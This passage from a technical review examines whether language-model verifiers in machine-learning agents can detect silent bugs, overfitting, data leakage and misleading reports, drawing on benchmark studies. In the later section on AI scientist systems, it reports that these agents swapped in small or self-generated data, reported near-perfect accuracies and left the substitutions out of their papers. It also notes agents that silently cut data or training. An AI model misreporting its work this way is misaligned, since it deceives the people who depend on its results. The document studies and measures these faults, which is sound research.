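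MLZero stops at the first FINISH, or after five attempts in the default setting, and does not rank candidates by score. A false accept therefore makes the faulty predictions the final result, while a false reject uses up one of the five attempts. The prompt has no threshold for "performance problems", so the model must judge whether an accuracy of 0.75 is poor for the task.

After a FIX, another language-model call writes a short summary of the error and a suggested remedy. Fang and colleagues tested these two parts on eight datasets:

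| What the coding model received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Summary and suggested remedy | 100% |
| Summary only | 75% |
| Shortened error message and the executer's analysis | 83% |

AIDE leaves its verifier's proposed fix out of the debugging prompt. The results suggest that including it would help, though with so few datasets, the difference between 75% and 83% may be chance.

MLZero failed on three of 46 datasets (6.5%), one because of a preprocessing error and two because of errors in implementing the algorithm. AIDE failed on 47.8%, most often because it called library functions that do not exist. These failure rates are weak evidence about silent bugs, because an agent failed only if it produced no valid result, and a correctly formatted file of bad predictions counted as a success. The paper's ablations don't measure how many faults the FINISH-or-FIX call catches either, because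 they remove the agent's memory or its knowledge of libraries but keep that call.

### A perfect score from a broken metric

An appendix to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) documents a real silent bug. In the task, which came from a contest, the program had to predict whether a person comparing two chatbots' answers would prefer the first, prefer the second, or call a tie. The metric was log loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the program gave to the actual outcome. A program that gives each outcome a probability of one third scores ln 3, or about 1.10. To score zero, it must give the actual outcome a probability of 1 in every comparison.

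The agent's program reported a log loss of 0.0. The data recorded each outcome as a 1 in one of three columns, and the program used the function idxmax to find the right column. This produced the columns' names, such as "winner_model_a", but a comment in the code wrongly described the output as the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The program then called a standard log-loss function with 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels. None of the names matched a number, and the function returned 0.0 without an error. The search treated this program as its best candidate, although the model behind it was unremarkable.

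The log alone would have shown that something was wrong, because people disagree about which of two answers is better and no model could legitimately be certain about every vote. But it would not have identified the cause, since a made-up score or leaked answers would also print 0.0. Finding the cause from the code requires knowledge of what idxmax returns, because a comment states the opposite. A faster test is to run the metric on arbitrary predictions, which a verifier that only reads cannot do. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave every comparison the same probabilities, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and again got 0.0.

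The bug was also easier to find because the number was impossible. If a similar bug had set the loss to zero for only a tenth of the comparisons, a true loss of 1.00 would have become 0.90, which would look like the loss of a good model.

The appendix does not mention whether a language model read the log before the search accepted the score. As a remedy, AIRA_2 computes scores outside the agent's program, on fixed data with hidden labels. After 24 hours, the agent's mean percentile rank against human competitors was 71.8 with this protocol and 56.8 without it. Only part of that gain can come from catching bugs like this one, because the protocol also stops the search from rewarding lucky data splits.

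### How often do models find silent bugs?

Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *BuggyMLE*. They had a language-model agent insert faults into working programs for 22 MLE-bench tasks, ran the programs to measure the damage, and asked other agents to find and repair the faults. They call a bug visible if it lowers the validation score that the program prints, and silent if it leaves that score intact and corrupts only the predictions for the test data. One silent bug shifted the program's label numbers by one, which left the validation score at 0.953 while the test score fell to 0.017.

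All ten models in the bug-by-bug analysis repaired silent bugs less often than visible ones. Unlike a verifier that reads one log, these agents could run commands and had been given a repository to debug, which implied that something was wrong. But they had to repair each bug, while a verifier only has to flag it. The repair rates therefore can't be read as detection rates, but there is no obvious reason why a log reader would find silent bugs easier to detect than visible ones.

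A good test score was weak evidence that a program was free of bugs. When each program contained ten bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 restored the test score to 92.2% of the original on average, but it repaired every bug in only three of the 22 programs. The bugs that a language-model judge rated most realistic were the ones agents repaired least often. Many of these look like ordinary design choices, such as a poorly set training option, and the agent that inserted them often added a comment justifying the change.

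When a bug has visible effects, a capable model can use them to look for the cause. Wu and colleagues trained a small model on this kind of repair. In one task with five bugs, the model reversed four at once, noticed that the validation AUC was still at chance level, and used that to trace the fifth.

Gwardys inserted 17 kinds of silent bug into 191 neural networks not used to tune the tool, then compared methods of catching them that use no language model. A training monitor similar to the rule-based tools above caught 48% of the bugs, while tests that probe the network directly with a single batch of data caught 78%. A training monitor can track gradients and other internal values that few programs print. A language model verifier therefore usually starts with less numerical evidence, although it can also read the code.

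Inserted bugs may be easier targets than real ones. Of 28 real bugs that other researchers had reproduced from the programming forum Stack Overflow, only three were of a kind that Gwardys's tests could detect.

### Comparing two logs

A suspicious number in a log is easier to recognise beside a normal one. Ko and colleagues compared logs for a different purpose, which was to grade MLE-World, their model that predicts a program's log without running it. They used a second language model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, to judge whether the predicted and real logs would lead an agent to make the same repair.

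Two crashes match only if they share the type of failure, the object involved and any detail that matters for the repair. "KeyError: age" and "KeyError: target" do not match, because different columns are missing. But a crash where a model built for 10 input columns received 12 matches one where a model built for 6 received 8, because the repair is the same.

Before developing the judge's prompt, the researchers set aside 120 test cases, which a person later labelled without seeing the judge's verdicts. Forty were pairs of crashes with the same type of exception, where the judge could not rely on the exception's name. The other 80 covered crashes of different types, crashes that appeared in only one of the two logs, clean runs and truncated output. The judge agreed with the human labels on 96.7% of all cases and on 93.3% of the 40 difficult pairs.

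That is good performance, but it relied on an unusually thorough prompt. Another language model refined the prompt over many rounds, and it contains pages of rules and worked examples, whereas AIDE defines a bug in one sentence. The result also concerns crashes more than silent bugs. For two clean runs, the judge compares the main scores and accepts a difference of up to 15%, so two programs with the same silent bug would match.

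One of its rules could still help a verifier inside an agent. Under this rule, the logs do not match if both print the size of the same dataset and one figure is more than twice the other. An agent that showed its verifier the parent program's log could apply the rule to the telephone run that kept 214 of 10,000 rows. The rule wouldn't help with a first draft, which has no parent, or when the parent had already lost the same rows.

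### Long and truncated logs

Agents often shorten a log before a model reads it. MLZero's default configuration limits standard output to 8,192 characters and standard error to 2,048. When its code shortens an error message, it keeps the beginning and the end and marks the gap. This is sensible for many training logs, because they tend to start with row counts and end with the final score.

Cutting the middle of a log can hide a fault that appears only there. Suppose a program trains five times on different parts of the data and scores 0.89, 0.89, 0.50, 0.89 and 0.89. The third run plainly failed, but the average printed at the end is an unremarkable 0.812, so cutting the third score removes the evidence of the failure.

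Ko and colleagues tested a similar cut when training MLE-World. They trained one version on complete logs and another on only the first and last 2,500 characters of each log. On 450 new programs, the predicted logs matched the real ones 59.5% of the time for the version trained on complete logs and 59.4% for the other. Most of the logs were too short for truncation to matter. In the full training set, nine out of ten target outputs were no longer than 617 tokens (short pieces of text), which is well under 5,000 characters. The researchers had also excluded 33,591 runs with progress bars, a common cause of very long logs. The experiment also measured how well a model learns to write logs, not how well it finds bugs in them. A test of verifiers would give them complete and shortened logs from runs with known silent bugs and count how many bugs they caught with each.

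### Bugs that leave no trace

Some faults happen after the last informative line of the log. The telephone program might measure its accuracy correctly and then swap "stayed" and "cancelled" when it writes the submission. The log would still show a validation accuracy of 0.812, but the test score would be about 0.188. Wu and colleagues found that faults in formatting and writing the output were the hardest to repair for every model except those they had trained on difficult examples.

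Other bugs make the result slightly worse but still plausible. If the telephone program accidentally ignores a useful column and scores 0.79 instead of 0.81, its log looks like the log of a correct program with a weaker model. Faulty hardware can have the same effect. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanently faulty GPUs, describes training runs in which no NaN appears and the loss falls, then settles at a higher level than on a healthy machine. Someone with only the faulty run's log would have no healthy run to compare it with.

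A third group of bugs affects behavior that training programs rarely measure. One of Gwardys's tests swaps a single image in a batch and checks that the predictions for the other images stay the same. It found a real bug in GCViT, a published image model whose predictions for one image depended on the other images in the batch. Nothing in a normal training log would reveal this bug.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe *Plumbline*, a system that Amazon uses to check the training of language models. They explain that a falling loss shows that the model is fitting the labels it receives, but not that the labels are right or that the program saves and reloads the model's weights correctly. In two months of checking five models on three training frameworks, they found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

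Plumbline makes one of these faults visible by filling every parameter with NaN before a program loads saved weights. If the loading code skips a parameter, the NaN remains, and an ordinary check can find it.

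## Can a log show overfitting?

AutoMind's is_overfitting field lists three signs of overfitting: a validation metric much worse than the training metric, a rising validation loss, and a log that shows overfitting. The last only restates the question. Luo and colleagues don't specify how large the gap between the metrics must be or how long the loss must rise.

Both signs have harmless explanations. They also concern only what happens inside one run, and an agent that compares many runs can overfit without leaving a sign in any of their logs.

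### Reading a training curve

In this invented run of the telephone task, a neural network trains on 8,000 customers and reports its progress after every epoch:

```
Epoch 1: train loss 0.571, val loss 0.560, val accuracy 0.738
Epoch 2: train loss 0.498, val loss 0.487, val accuracy 0.779
Epoch 3: train loss 0.447, val loss 0.449, val accuracy 0.801
Epoch 4: train loss 0.409, val loss 0.437, val accuracy 0.811
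Epoch 5: train loss 0.371, val loss 0.446, val accuracy 0.812
Epoch 6: train loss 0.330, val loss 0.468, val accuracy 0.809
Epoch 7: train loss 0.288, val loss 0.503, val accuracy 0.806
```

Both losses fall up to epoch 4, so the network is learning patterns that also hold for new customers. In epochs 1 and 2 the validation loss is lower than the training loss. This is common because many programs average the training loss over the whole epoch, while the model is still improving, but measure the validation loss at the end. From epoch 5 on, the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, which is the classic sign of overfitting.

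The accuracy barely changes because, unlike the loss, it doesn't depend on how confident each prediction was. If the network gave a 10% chance of cancelling to a customer who did cancel, that mistake adds −ln 0.10, or 2.30, to the total loss. If further training lowers the probability to 1%, the same mistake adds 4.61. Twenty such customers out of 2,000 raise the average loss by 0.023 without any change in predicted class. The model from epoch 7 is half a point worse than the one from epoch 4 if the telephone company scores by accuracy, but the difference is serious if it scores by log loss. A verifier therefore has to read the curve with the task's metric in mind.

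A curve can also reveal the opposite problem, a model that has not trained enough. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe such a case from AIRA_2, on a task about magnetic interactions between atoms. The agent added a second prediction target and the score dropped. It read the log and noticed that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, and that the loss was still improving. It kept the idea, trained a larger model for longer, and won a bronze medal. Later changes raised the result to gold. This is one trajectory that the researchers picked out as impressive, but it shows an inference that the agent couldn't have made from the final score alone.

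Ordinary software can also read training curves. *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (2024) presents OverfitGuard, which uses time-series classifiers (models that sort sequences of numbers into categories) to detect overfitting from a network's training history. Such a tool needs the history as numbers. If a program prints only its final score, neither the tool nor a language model can detect overfitting from the log.

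### Two false alarms

The seven epochs above don't show whether the program submits an overfitted model, because that depends on what it does next. One program might train for another thirteen epochs and use whatever model it has at the end. Another might end like this:

```
No improvement for 3 epochs, stopping
Restored weights from epoch 4
Validation accuracy: 0.811
```

This is early stopping, in which the program stops training when the validation loss no longer improves and goes back to the best model it had. The rise in epochs 5 to 7 did no harm because the program threw those versions away. But AutoMind's definition, read literally, still applies because the validation loss was increasing.

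AutoMind's planning prompt for new drafts asks for methods that prevent overfitting, such as early stopping. Early stopping ends training once validation loss has stopped improving, so the log will usually end with a few epochs of rising loss. Programs that follow the prompt's advice are therefore the most likely to show this sign of overfitting.

A verifier can check that the restoration worked by comparing the final accuracy with the one from epoch 4. The two should match, but they don't always. AutoMind prompts the coding model to build neural networks with the PyTorch library and not to save intermediate files, so the program must keep its best weights in memory. The obvious way to do this in PyTorch stores a reference to the live weights instead of a copy, so later epochs overwrite the saved weights. The program would still print "Restored weights from epoch 4", but the accuracy below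 that line would be 0.806, as in epoch 7.

A random forest can raise a false alarm through the gap between its scores. Suppose another candidate prints this:

```
Training accuracy: 1.000
Validation accuracy: 0.823
```

A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote. Each tree trains on its own random sample of 8,000 draws, with replacement, from the 8,000 training customers, so each customer appears in about 63% of the samples. In the standard form, each tree grows until it classifies its whole sample correctly, so about 63% of the trees have memorised a given customer's label and outvote the rest. The forest would get nearly every training customer right even if the labels were shuffled, provided that no two customers had identical records. Its training accuracy therefore contains almost no information. Common libraries can print a better figure, which counts for each customer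 only the votes of the trees that were not trained on that customer.

The overfitted telephone run from the start of this report had nearly the same training accuracy, 0.998, but a validation accuracy of 0.741, hardly better than always guessing "stayed". The validation score separates it from the forest, and the search already ranks candidates by that score. Since 0.741 is a fair measurement of a poor model, the run ranks near the bottom even if the verifier fails to mark it as overfitted. But if the verifier marks the forest as overfitted and the agent acts on the mark, the agent may give up its best candidate. Within one run, a diagnosis of overfitting is therefore useful as advice on what to change next, such as using a smaller model or fewer epochs, but it is a bad reason to reject a program.

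### The luckiest of a hundred candidates

The validation score stops being a fair measurement once the agent uses it to choose. Imagine 100 candidates for the telephone task, each of which would be right for exactly 80% of all possible customers. The agent scores each on 2,000 validation customers. By chance some candidates will meet slightly easier customers than others, and the standard error of a score is

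√(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000) = 0.0089,

or about 0.9 percentage points. Most scores will fall between 78.2% and 81.8%. The agent keeps the highest. For 100 independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest lies on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will show about 82.2%. On new customers it will be right 80% of the time, like all the others.

The size of this illusion depends much more on the validation set than on the number of candidates. For independent candidates with a true accuracy of 80%, the winner looks too good by this many percentage points on average:

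| Candidates | 200 validation examples | 2,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

If all candidates are equally good, choosing the one with the highest score only makes the agent's estimate of its accuracy unreliable. If one candidate is better, the agent may also fail to choose it. Suppose one candidate has a true accuracy of 81% and the other 99 have 80%. The better candidate would outscore any single other candidate 79% of the time, but it would outscore all 99 only about 10% of the time, because at least one of them usually scores higher by chance.

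No single log can show overfitting. The winner's log contains a correct program, a correct calculation and an accurate report of how many of the 2,000 customers the program predicted correctly. The evidence of selection is in the 99 other logs, which AIDE's and AutoMind's verifiers don't receive. Even perfect reasoning about the winner's log could not establish whether 82.2% came from the only program the agent ran or from the luckiest of a hundred programs. A few lines of ordinary code could at least estimate how much to discount the score, since the agent's software tracks how many candidates it has scored and could count the validation rows.

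Real candidates are not independent, which makes the illusion smaller. Most of them descend from a common parent and misjudge many of the same customers. If two equally good versions of a program disagree about only 40 of the 2,000 customers, luck can separate their scores only through those 40, and the scores will typically differ by about 0.3 points. Two independent programs would typically differ by 1.3. More generally, if every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the winner's expected advantage is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 2.2 points to 0.7. Luck that all candidates share raises or lowers their scores together and doesn't affect the ranking. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites a 2019 proof by Horia Mania and colleagues that the more often models agree with each other, the less their developers overfit by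 reusing the same test data.

Adaptation has the opposite effect. The calculation assumes that the candidates exist before anyone looks at the scores, but an agent writes each program in response to earlier results and can gradually fit its programs to the validation data. *cua-speedrun* (2026) gives a clear example. A coding agent had to find a method that estimates a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. It could test each method on six models by fitting it to five and predicting the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. Over 34 candidate methods, the average error on these models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. All of the apparent progress came from fitting the methods to the six models. A person might be suspicious of an error of 0.01 on such a small set,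 but each measurement behind it was correct.

### What the wrong choice cost in 2025

Toledo and colleagues measured overfitting in machine-learning agents in July 2025. They followed AIDE through 24 hours of search and compared the medal rate implied by its own validation scores with the rate it would actually have achieved. The implied rate kept rising while the actual rate levelled off and even fell slightly, so for part of the day the agent was using computation to raise its validation scores without improving its actual medal rate.

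They then asked where the harm occurred. The gain of 9 to 13 percentage points already mentioned, which their detailed results put at 9 to 11.6, came from using test scores for the final choice alone. Letting the agents use them during the search as well gave these total gains:

| Agent | Gain in medal rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 9.4 |
| Evolutionary search | 12.4 |
| Greedy search with new prompts | 15.0 |
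| AIDE | 16.6 |

Correcting only the final choice closed the whole gap for tree search and evolution. It closed more than 60% of the gap for the two greedy agents, which always improve the current leader, and the rest came from following the wrong leader earlier. The right program was usually near the top of the validation ranking, and taking the best test score among the top three candidates recovered about 10 points.

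These figures overstate what a better selection method could achieve. An oracle that picks the highest test score also benefits from luck, here on the test data. Among 100 equally good programs, it would find one that scored a point or two higher by chance, which can be enough for a medal on MLE-bench. Some of the 9 to 13 points are therefore out of reach for any method that can't see the test scores. Toledo and colleagues call the problem systematic overfitting, but their experiment doesn't separate the possible causes. A validation score can mislead because the agent has adapted to the validation data or because the program measured its own performance badly.

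### Taking the scoring away from the agent

Eight months later, several of the same researchers tested which of these it was. They built AIRA_2 around a procedure called Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Before the search begins, Hambardzumyan and colleagues make a single random split of the labelled data, with 80% for training, 10% for the search and 10% for the final selection. In the telephone task that would mean 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 customers. The agent sees only the labels of the 8,000. When it submits a solution, separate software uses the solution to predict the labels of the 1,000 search customers, compares the predictions with the hidden labels, and returns only the score. The other 1,000 customers are used only after the search, when their labels decide which candidate to submit.

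This removes several sources of error. A program can no longer report a made-up score or choose an easy validation set. A bug in its scoring code, like the one behind the perfect log loss, does not affect the ranking. A language model also doesn't have to copy a number out of a log. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list brittle output parsing among the things that corrupted earlier searches.

They compared the full system with a version in which programs chose their own validation procedure and reported their own results. The figures are average percentile ranks against human competitors on 30 tasks from MLE-bench:

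| Hours of search | With hidden evaluation | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives somewhat smaller differences, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, and each average has a standard error of about four points. It is still clear that the full system kept improving with two more days of computation, while results with self-reported scores did not improve.

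The most direct evidence on overfitting comes from comparing two ways of choosing the winning program: by its score on the search set, which AIRA_2 had optimised against for 72 hours, or by its score on an untouched selection set. If AIRA_2 had fitted its programs to the peculiarities of the search set, choosing by that set should have given worse and worse results over time, and choosing by the selection set should have been clearly better. Instead, test performance rose steadily under both methods, and the difference between them was marginal. Choosing by the test scores themselves would have gained only about four more percentile points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier studies came from noise in the evaluation and not from memorised data, but they add that real overfitting may still appear when agents get more computation.

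The table supports them in a way the paper doesn't discuss. Overfitting through repeated selection should build up as the search goes on, but the gap was already 16.5 points after three hours. That fits better with scores that were unreliable from the start, though it isn't conclusive, because three hours on eight GPUs is a fair amount of searching.

The luckiest-of-a-hundred effect also comes from noise, but under a fixed evaluation the candidates share more of the luck. Suppose two telephone programs contain the same model, and each draws its own 2,000 validation customers from the 10,000. Their scores will typically differ by about a point even though the models are identical. On one fixed set, they would get identical scores. When every program picks its own split, the errors in their scores are less correlated, which makes selection less reliable. The scores also reflect differences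 in method, since one program may average five splits while another uses a single small one.

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the procedure's parts, because the weaker version dropped them all together. The comparison of the two hidden sets shows that a separate set for the final choice contributes little, but how the remaining benefit divides between fixed splits and protection from faulty or invented scores is unknown. The gold medal rates suggest that the protection matters more. After 24 hours the full system won gold medals in 32.2% of attempts and the weaker one in 30.7%, practically the same, despite the 15-point difference in average rank. This would make sense if hidden evaluation mostly rescued searches that a false score would have ruined, and did less for searches that were going well.

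*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a September study of stronger agents, still finds a gap between the submission an agent picks and the best one it produced, especially for strategies that share little information between attempts. The study tried remedies such as strict validation rules in the prompt, but had too few runs for firm conclusions. It suggests that the gap may grow with the number of different validation methods among the candidates rather than the number of candidates. This hypothesis agrees well with AIRA_2's result, but nobody has tested it. If it is right, an agent could get much of the benefit by fixing the validation split in advance, even without hiding any labels.

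Hidden evaluation leaves less data for training and requires someone to prepare the splits for each task. AIRA_2 never trains on the 20% of labelled data it holds back, even for the final submission. Smaller evaluation sets also make each score noisier. With 1,000 customers, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 1.3 points, compared with 0.9 for 2,000. The agent still did better with hidden evaluation, which suggests how unreliable the self-reported scores had been.

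### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

In June 2026, Bertran and colleagues proposed an explanation for why 72 hours of optimising against the same examples would do so little harm, and tested it on research agents. Machine-learning researchers reuse the same benchmarks for years, which ought to cause heavy overfitting, yet a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little evidence of it. Bertran and colleagues hypothesise that this is because successful strategies are short. A good result usually comes from a few familiar choices, such as a type of model, an optimiser and a learning rate, and so few choices leave little room to fit the quirks of a validation set.

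The mathematics behind this is a counting argument. Suppose that the agent can only end up with one of *M* models, and that this list is fixed before anyone looks at the validation data. Each model's score on *n* examples may be off by luck, but large errors are rare. Adding up the small probabilities for all *M* models gives a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the scores differs from its true value by more than

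√( ln(2*M*/δ) / 2*n* ).

For 100 models, 2,000 examples and 95% confidence, this comes to 4.6 percentage points. That is about twice the winner's average luck calculated earlier, because the guarantee has to cover unlucky cases too. The guarantee depends on *M* only through its logarithm, so even an enormous list can be harmless if *n* is large.

An agent that sees exact scores could in principle produce almost any final model, which makes *M* hard to count. Bertran and colleagues therefore used two methods to limit how much information from the validation data could reach the final model.

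One approach was to limit what the agent sees. After each attempt, it learns only whether the new model beat the best one so far. If it may make 50 attempts and improve at most seven times, the validation data can affect the seventh improved model only through which attempts counted as improvements. The first attempt always counts, so the other six fall among the remaining 49, which gives about 14 million possibilities. With 5,000 validation examples, the guaranteed margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. For classification tasks, a sharper formula reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points.

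The other approach was to limit what the agent passes on. An explorer searches as usual, with exact scores. A second model compresses the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third, the reproducer, has to rebuild the model from this prompt and the training data, without the validation data or any of the explorer's code. The prompts are often barely readable. One begins "12L 768 6h128 rope rmsn", which a capable model can decode as the design of a 12-layer language model. If the rebuilt model performs as well as the original, the explorer's success cannot have depended on much information about the validation set.

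Claude Opus filled all three roles, on eight datasets ranging from census tables to image generation. The explorers made 41 successive improvements. With prompts of either 32 or 64 tokens, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, in 38 cases. The three failures were on image classification, where the short prompt left out necessary details. Reproducers with an empty prompt only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the later gains came from the prompts. On all eight datasets, agents told only whether they had improved did as well on new data as agents given exact scores, or slightly better.

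The 5% criterion is generous. For a model with 94% accuracy, it allows a shortfall of 4.7 points, more than twice what the best of 100 candidates would gain by luck on 2,000 examples, so successful reproduction doesn't rule out selection overfitting of ordinary size. The formal guarantee for the prompts is also weak. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 2,000 validation examples, it allows a 32-token prompt's validation accuracy to differ from its true accuracy by 30 points. Bertran and colleagues accept that the bound is loose, because it counts every meaningless string of tokens as a possible strategy. Scores on data that the explorers never saw are better evidence. They stayed close to the validation scores throughout, and differed from them by at most 1.9 points in the runs with yes-or-no feedback on five classification tasks.

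However, the conditions made overfitting less likely. Seven of the eight datasets had at least 5,000 validation examples, and the eighth, a text dataset, had five million tokens. As in AIRA_2, the split was fixed and software outside the agent computed the scores. Neither result contradicts *cua-speedrun*, where the search overfitted to six models. A short description limits how far a score can differ from its true value, but the limit also depends on the number of examples, *n*, and with six examples almost any description is long enough to overfit.

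Bertran and colleagues also tested whether reproduction fails when an explorer overfits. They gave explorers the validation examples, told them to maximise the validation score by any means, and in several tasks made the validation set much smaller. The explorers soon began to train on the validation data. For 38 of 102 improvements, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer in all 38 of these cases and in 6 of the other 64. Treating a failed reproduction as a sign of overfitting therefore gave a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 9%.

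These were crude cases, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would detect a drift of two or three points. It does measure whether a score holds up when someone rebuilds the model without the validation data, which no reader can determine from a single log. Each check takes at least one more training run, so it is practical for the program an agent is about to submit, but hardly for every candidate in the search.

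## Can it catch leaked data, swapped metrics and selective reporting?

Most bugs lower a program's score, but data leakage, in which information from the validation or test data reaches training, raises it. Switching to a more favorable metric or reporting only the runs that went well can also raise it. In each case, the program does what its code specifies, the numbers in the log are consistent, and the candidate ranks higher, so a verifier must flag a run that looks successful.

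### A leak in one line

Suppose a program for the telephone task adds a column, area_rate, with the share of customers in each postcode who cancelled:

```
train["area_rate"] = train.groupby("postcode")["cancelled"].transform("mean")
fit, val = train_test_split(train, test_size=2000)
model.fit(fit[columns], fit["cancelled"])
print("Validation accuracy:", model.score(val[columns], val["cancelled"]))
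```

Its log is unremarkable:

```
Loaded train.csv: 10000 rows
Training on 8000 rows, validating on 2000
Validation accuracy: 0.846
Saved submission.csv (2500 rows)
```

The program calculates the rates before it splits the data, so each customer's own label goes into that customer's area_rate. If every postcode has five labelled customers and postcodes have no effect on cancelling, the column will average (1 + 4 × 0.27) / 5, or 0.416, for customers who cancelled and (0 + 4 × 0.27) / 5, or 0.216, for those who stayed. The column will seem to predict cancellations as well in the validation data as in the training data, even though it has no real predictive value. Test customers have no labels to contribute to the rates, so the difference disappears for them, and a model that relies on it will do worse than its validation score suggests.

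If the program calculated the rates from the 8,000 training customers alone, the model would still rely too heavily on the column, but the validation score would reflect the resulting errors.

A verifier can find this leak only by noticing the order of two lines in the code, each of which is ordinary on its own. An accuracy of 0.846 after a series of candidates at 0.81 might look suspicious, but a real improvement could produce the same scores.

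A swapped metric can be just as hard to see. If the company wants accuracy and the program prints "Validation score: 0.88", the number may be an AUC, and the verifier has to compare the code with the task description to find out. Selective reporting, such as running one model with 20 random seeds and reporting only the best result, may leave no evidence in the best run's log.

### What two AI scientist systems did

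*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether such faults occur in two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, and whether a language model can detect them. These systems take a research project from the idea to a written paper. Because language models may have seen existing benchmarks during training, the researchers invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. A program must learn to accept or reject sequences of symbols, which come in four shapes and four colours, according to a hidden rule. The rule combines conditions such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red".

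The leakage test used data in which 20% or 30% of the validation and test labels were randomly flipped. A program that has not trained on the test data cannot predict which of its labels were flipped, so its test accuracy should not be much above 80% or 70%. Neither The AI Scientist-v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data in its 20 runs. But The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four runs, because it had replaced the supplied data with a small sample or with data it had generated itself. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed them.

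*Beyond Execution* (2026) describes this as a general problem with agents that reproduce research. When an experiment is hard to run, an agent may silently use less data, fewer training steps or random weights.

For the metric test, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah defined a shape-weighted accuracy,

SWA = Σ *c*<sub>i</sub> · [prediction *i* is correct] / Σ *c*<sub>i</sub>,

where *c*<sub>i</sub> is the number of different shapes in sequence *i*. A colour-weighted accuracy counts colours instead. The two are equally reasonable, but by flipping labels only among the sequences with the most shapes or colours, the researchers could make either one look worse. They found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose the more flattering metric. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the prompt: when the shape-weighted metric came first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, whichever metric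 the flipped labels favoured. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs, and used measures such as the F1 score or the training loss instead.

Both systems were also careless in choosing benchmarks. When asked to pick four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist-v2 picked from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time when the prompt included the best previous scores, and 18% of the time when it didn't.

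The clearest fault was in how the systems select results. Both use a language model to judge finished candidates, and both let it see the test scores. From each of 20 projects, the researchers took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A selection step that ignored test scores would have chosen as before:

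| Candidate chosen, share of 200 trials | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist-v2: best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist-v2: worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The selection step shouldn't have access to test scores, even though a careful person might also distrust a candidate whose test score is far below its validation score. Once a system uses test scores to choose candidates, the test set becomes another validation set. Repeated selection can then overfit to it, and no untouched data remains to measure the result.

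### Eight hundred test cases

For the detection experiment, the researchers assembled 200 cases for each of the four faults, half with the fault and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, had to answer yes or no for each case and give its evidence. It received only the task description and the finished paper in one condition, and the code and logs as well in the other.

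The prompts were much more specific than AIDE's single question about bugs. The leakage rules required the model to check whether the program used test data in training, feature extraction or tuning, and whether it kept the splits separate. To detect selective reporting, the model received the code and logs from all attempted experiments, not just those from the experiment reported in the paper.

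| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | True positive rate, with logs and code | False positive rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

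With only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. On leakage it did slightly worse, flagging 47% of the leaky projects and 56% of the sound ones. With the logs and code, it caught 83% of the leaky projects and wrongly flagged 22% of the sound ones. This was the largest improvement of the four, probably because leakage depends on which data the code uses and when. Half of the cases were faulty, so a larger share of flags would be wrong where faults are rarer.

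Selective reporting had the lowest true positive rate, even though the model had the record of the other attempts. The published prompt describes selective reporting at length but ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage. This looks like a copying mistake, and if the experiment used the same wording, the mistake may have lowered the rate.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah conclude that logs help a great deal and that code helps further, but their results table has no condition with logs alone. The experiment therefore can't show how much a verifier could learn from a log without the code. A verifier would learn nothing about the postcode leak from the log alone.

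### Planted faults and natural ones

Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in what the two systems produced, so the researchers added these faults by hand. For leakage, they changed the code to include the test data in the training data and altered the logs to match. This is about as crude as a leak can be, and a reader can find it by checking what goes into the training step. In the postcode example, only a summary of the validation labels enters the training step, not the validation rows themselves. A verifier that catches 83% of crude leaks may catch far fewer subtle ones.

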